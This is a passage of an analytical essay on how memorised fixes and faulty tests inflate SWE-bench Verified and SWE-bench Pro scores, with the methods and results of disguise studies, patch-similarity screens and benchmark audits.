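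Short answers are also more likely to be identical, because longer ones have more places to diverge. Claude's answers to these two tasks averaged 154 and 256 tokens, compared with more than 1,000 for all six tasks that Song counts as genuine reasoning. Song also deliberately chose hard controls, which fewer than half of the systems on public leaderboards had solved. A fair control would be an easy bug, newer than the model, whose reporter had suggested the fix. Song acknowledges that nine tasks and one model are too few to generalize from.

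The astropy-13236 result is more informative. In OpenAI's probe, Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted a comment and several lines of code from this task, yet Claude Opus 4.6 wrote five different solutions and none passed. Song concludes that the task was wrongly labeled as contaminated, at least for the newer model. OpenAI's example suggests another explanation. The gold patch only deletes code, and the lines Opus 4.5 quoted are the deleted ones. Quoting them showed that the model remembered the old code, which any agent can read for itself.

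Agents rarely submit the developers' fix (the gold patch) word for word. In November 2025, the SWE-bench team (2025) compared the patches that companies and researchers had submitted to its leaderboards with the gold patches, ignoring comments and any extra files. On Verified, an average of 6.7% of an agent's patches (about 34 of 500) contained the whole gold patch exactly, and no normal submission exceeded 13%. Some of those matches will be short fixes that any competent programmer would write the same way. But an agent that remembers a fix may still rewrite it over a long session of editing and testing, so the number of exact copies cannot show how many tasks it solved with the help of memory.

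## How much memory changes agents' scores, and what replaced the benchmark

Liang and colleagues had models name files and rewrite functions, but they never ran an agent on a complete task or ran the hidden tests on a finished patch. The best agents solved roughly 350 tasks in mid-2025, but these results don't show how many they would have failed without memory. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the benchmark's projects, but that is far too expensive for a frontier model. Later researchers have used cheaper methods: disguising the code, discarding tasks that look memorized, and counting passes on tasks that should be nearly impossible.

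### Disguising the code

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published the study that hides the projects' familiar names and layout. They first checked what the models recalled. Human experts split each issue into pieces, from general to specific. They gave the model the task's ID and the first few pieces, then more in each round, and looked for correct details that the prompt had not yet revealed. Every model produced such details for more than 65% of the Verified tasks.

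The 65% figure may overstate memorization because it includes naming the right file or the right idea for a repair, and a good programmer can often do either from half a bug report. Without the same check on issues newer than the models, nobody can say how much of the 65% is ordinary inference. Models recalled parts of the patch or the tests for 18% of tasks, which is better evidence of memory.

Their method, SchrodingerRepo, then changes each task in four ways:

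- A language model rewords the issue, and another checks that no requirement has gone missing.
- A translation program renames the project's own folders, files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The agent reads and types only the new names, and the program converts its commands back before running them on the real code.
- Functions and classes in the files that the gold patch changes appear in a different order.
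- A model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

For the last two changes, Chen and colleagues kept a version only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. They gave every model the same simple scaffold, mini-swe-agent, and up to 250 actions per task.

| Model | Pass rate, original | Pass rate, disguised | Change in points | Average actions per task |
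|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 | 51 → 92 |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so it probably overstates the drop on the full set. On all 500 tasks, the drop ranges from 6.0 to 11.2 points.

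Renaming accounts for most of the drop, lowering the three other models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on its own. Rewording the issue makes no difference to GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4-mini and lowers DeepSeek's score by 2 points, while rewriting the code around the bug lowers scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. That last drop might be larger if agents were mostly pasting in fixes from memory, because the memorized lines would no longer fit. This is only weak evidence against pasting, though, because an agent can adapt a fix it remembers.

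For GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, more than 80% of the extra actions went into finding, reading and probing code. In `django__django-11999`, Django overwrites a method the user has defined. With the original names, the agent searched for the method's name, found the responsible line and finished in 37 actions. With the names disguised, it took 217 actions to submit the same patch. That run came close to the limit of 250 actions, so some agents may have failed because they ran out of actions.

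### Is it memory, or just worse names?

A programmer new to Django can guess that a `QuerySet` has something to do with database queries, but its replacement, `LedgerSuite`, suggests accounting. The renaming therefore removes information that would help even someone who had never seen the project, along with whatever the model remembers.

Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out with 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, all newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. They conclude that the disguise itself doesn't make tasks harder, but the equal pass rates are weak support for this. On Verified, the disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's passes by about a quarter. The same proportional loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance variation could easily hide.

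The effort figures are more convincing. Renaming increased the number of actions by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks. If bad names alone caused the slowdown, they should have slowed the agent about as much on both sets. GPT-5.4-mini seems to be familiar with the Verified projects, and the renaming takes that advantage away.

But the newer tasks come from a different mix of projects, so the comparison cannot separate memory of particular fixes from familiarity with the code. Separating the two would require disguising new issues from Django, scikit-learn and the other original projects.

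Another of their experiments suggests that renaming can lower scores even when no memorized SWE-bench fix could help. They asked the models 144 questions about the code of Conan, Reflex and Streamlink, three projects that are not in SWE-bench. After renaming, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, while DeepSeek's hardly changed.

I therefore read the drop of 6 to 11 points as a rough estimate of the effect of removing familiar names, with memory of specific fixes accounting for an unknown part of it. The total effect of memory could be larger, because a model might still recognize Django from how the code behaves. Even so, agents kept between three quarters and nine tenths of their original passes when the names were disguised.

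### Discarding the tasks that look memorized

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model, Anthropic looked for signs of copying in the finished patches rather than changing the tasks.

A Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely it is that the agent memorized the fix. It looks for code that matches word for word where other solutions were possible, and for distinctive comments. It has instructions to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program flags patches that share long stretches of comments with the gold patch. If either check flags even one attempt by any model, Anthropic removes that task for all models and recalculates the scores.

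Any cutoff is arbitrary, so the company repeated the calculation across the whole range. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at every cutoff. On the full Verified set, it scored 93.9% to Opus 4.6's 80.8%, a lead of 13.1 points. A cutoff of 0.7 removes between 8% and 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks. At that cutoff, its lead shrank by at most 3.5 points, which leaves a lead of at least 9.6 points on Verified.

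The same charts show a sign of memorization. As the filter loosens and the suspicious tasks return, the older models' pass rates fall, evidently because those tasks are harder, while Mythos Preview's stays about level. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the tasks. In one case the model developed and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the official one and reproduced its exact helper functions.

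Like any comparison with the gold patch, the screen misses an agent that writes its own solution but remembers which file contains the bug, or remembers that the developers tried the obvious repair and rejected it. The screen is also little help in working out how high the scores should be, because if memory added ten points to both models' scores, one model's lead over the other would not change.

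This matters when people compare models from different companies. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a blog post written soon after the release of GPT-5.5, quotes a footnote in which Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 keeps its lead over Opus 4.6 without the flagged tasks. The post objects that Anthropic still advertised the unfiltered score of 64.3%, against 58.6% for GPT-5.5, without identifying those tasks. The footnote doesn't establish whether Opus 4.7 would also keep its lead over GPT-5.5 if they were removed.

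Anthropic's later system cards give the screen less space. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported 95.5% on Verified for Mythos 5 and referred readers to the April card for the screening. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 96.0% and did not mention a screen in its SWE-bench section. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had dropped Verified from its SWE-bench results.

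### How faulty tests reward memory

OpenAI had stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, arguing that the benchmark was contaminated and that many of the remaining tasks were unfair. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. Another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

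In 49 of the tasks, the tests require implementation details that the issue doesn't mention, like the function name in the pylint example. In another 26, they check for behavior that the issue doesn't describe. `sympy__sympy-18199`, for example, comes from a pull request that fixed three separate problems in a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic. The agent sees a description of only one, but the tests cover all three. An agent that does only what the issue describes will fail, while one that remembers the pull request has a good chance of passing.

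GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was `django__django-14725`, whose tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't mention. The model's reasoning described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in 4.1. Even if the model learned this from Django's release notes, it's an unfair advantage, because the agent is supposed to be working on code from before the parameter existed.

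If memory explained all 31 successes, it would have added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. But OpenAI published the reasoning for only one of them, and an agent can sometimes guess a missing requirement from the conventions in the surrounding code.

An agent that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was 80.9% and progress had slowed, as you would expect near such a ceiling. Five months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0%, so it failed about 20 tasks per run. Even if all 20 were flawed, it must have passed about 62 of the tasks that the engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible.

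Some of those 62 passes probably came from better guesses about what the developers wanted, and the engineers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks. Memory is an obvious possible explanation for the rest. Nobody has published a breakdown, but a two-point difference between models at this level is very weak evidence of which one is the better programmer.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them public. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

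It did so mainly because of faulty tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was weak tests, which make a task easier by letting incomplete solutions pass. Another 25% or so have flaws that should mostly cause good solutions to fail, such as overly strict tests and missing requirements. The best model scored 80.3%, a few points more than it could have earned by passing all the other tasks, so it must have passed some of these unfair ones too.

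It is less clear whether memory helped on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified. In April, Anthropic described Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage", although its own screen had found signs of memorization there. By June, the company had changed the description to "reduced" leakage. It still listed the benchmark in September, when it reported 81.2% for Fable 5.1, barely above Mythos 5's 80.3% in June.

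### What could replace them

Newly collected tasks are the most direct protection against memorized fixes. With SWE-rebench, a developer can test a model on bugs that nobody had fixed when its training ended. The next model may have trained on those fixes, so somebody has to keep collecting and checking new tasks. These task sets also tend to be small, and a model's familiarity with a well-known project can still raise its score.

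Tasks written from scratch have no public fix for a model to memorize, at least until the tasks themselves circulate. DeepSWE has 113 such tasks, and Anthropic reported 68.8% on it for Opus 5, far below the model's 96.0% on Verified. DeepSWE's tasks are also longer, so the gap doesn't measure memory. Tasks written from scratch can still have unfair tests. When Anthropic examined Fable 5.1's failures, it found valid solutions that the hidden tests had rejected because the test writers had a single reference solution in mind. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI found the same problem in both of its audits.

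The company Cognition tried to reduce this problem with FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks written by the projects' own maintainers and graded on code quality as well as tests. The grading involves new judgment calls, such as counting any change outside the task's scope as a failure. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's score fell when the model worked harder, partly because it added small, unrequested improvements. The tasks also come from real pull requests in public projects, so the original fixes may be in training data.

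Developers can keep using old tasks if they disguise them or check patches for similarity. A similarity check is easy to run because it needs only the finished patches, but it doesn't detect when a model remembers only the idea or location of a fix. SchrodingerRepo also addresses remembered locations, but it removes helpful names and makes runs much longer. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the models read 2.4 to 3.6 times as many tokens per task.

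Keeping tasks private protects them for longer. For example, 76 of the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE are private. But outsiders then have to trust that the tests are fair. Engineers found the flaws in Verified and SWE-bench Pro only because they could compare the issues, the tests and the official fixes.
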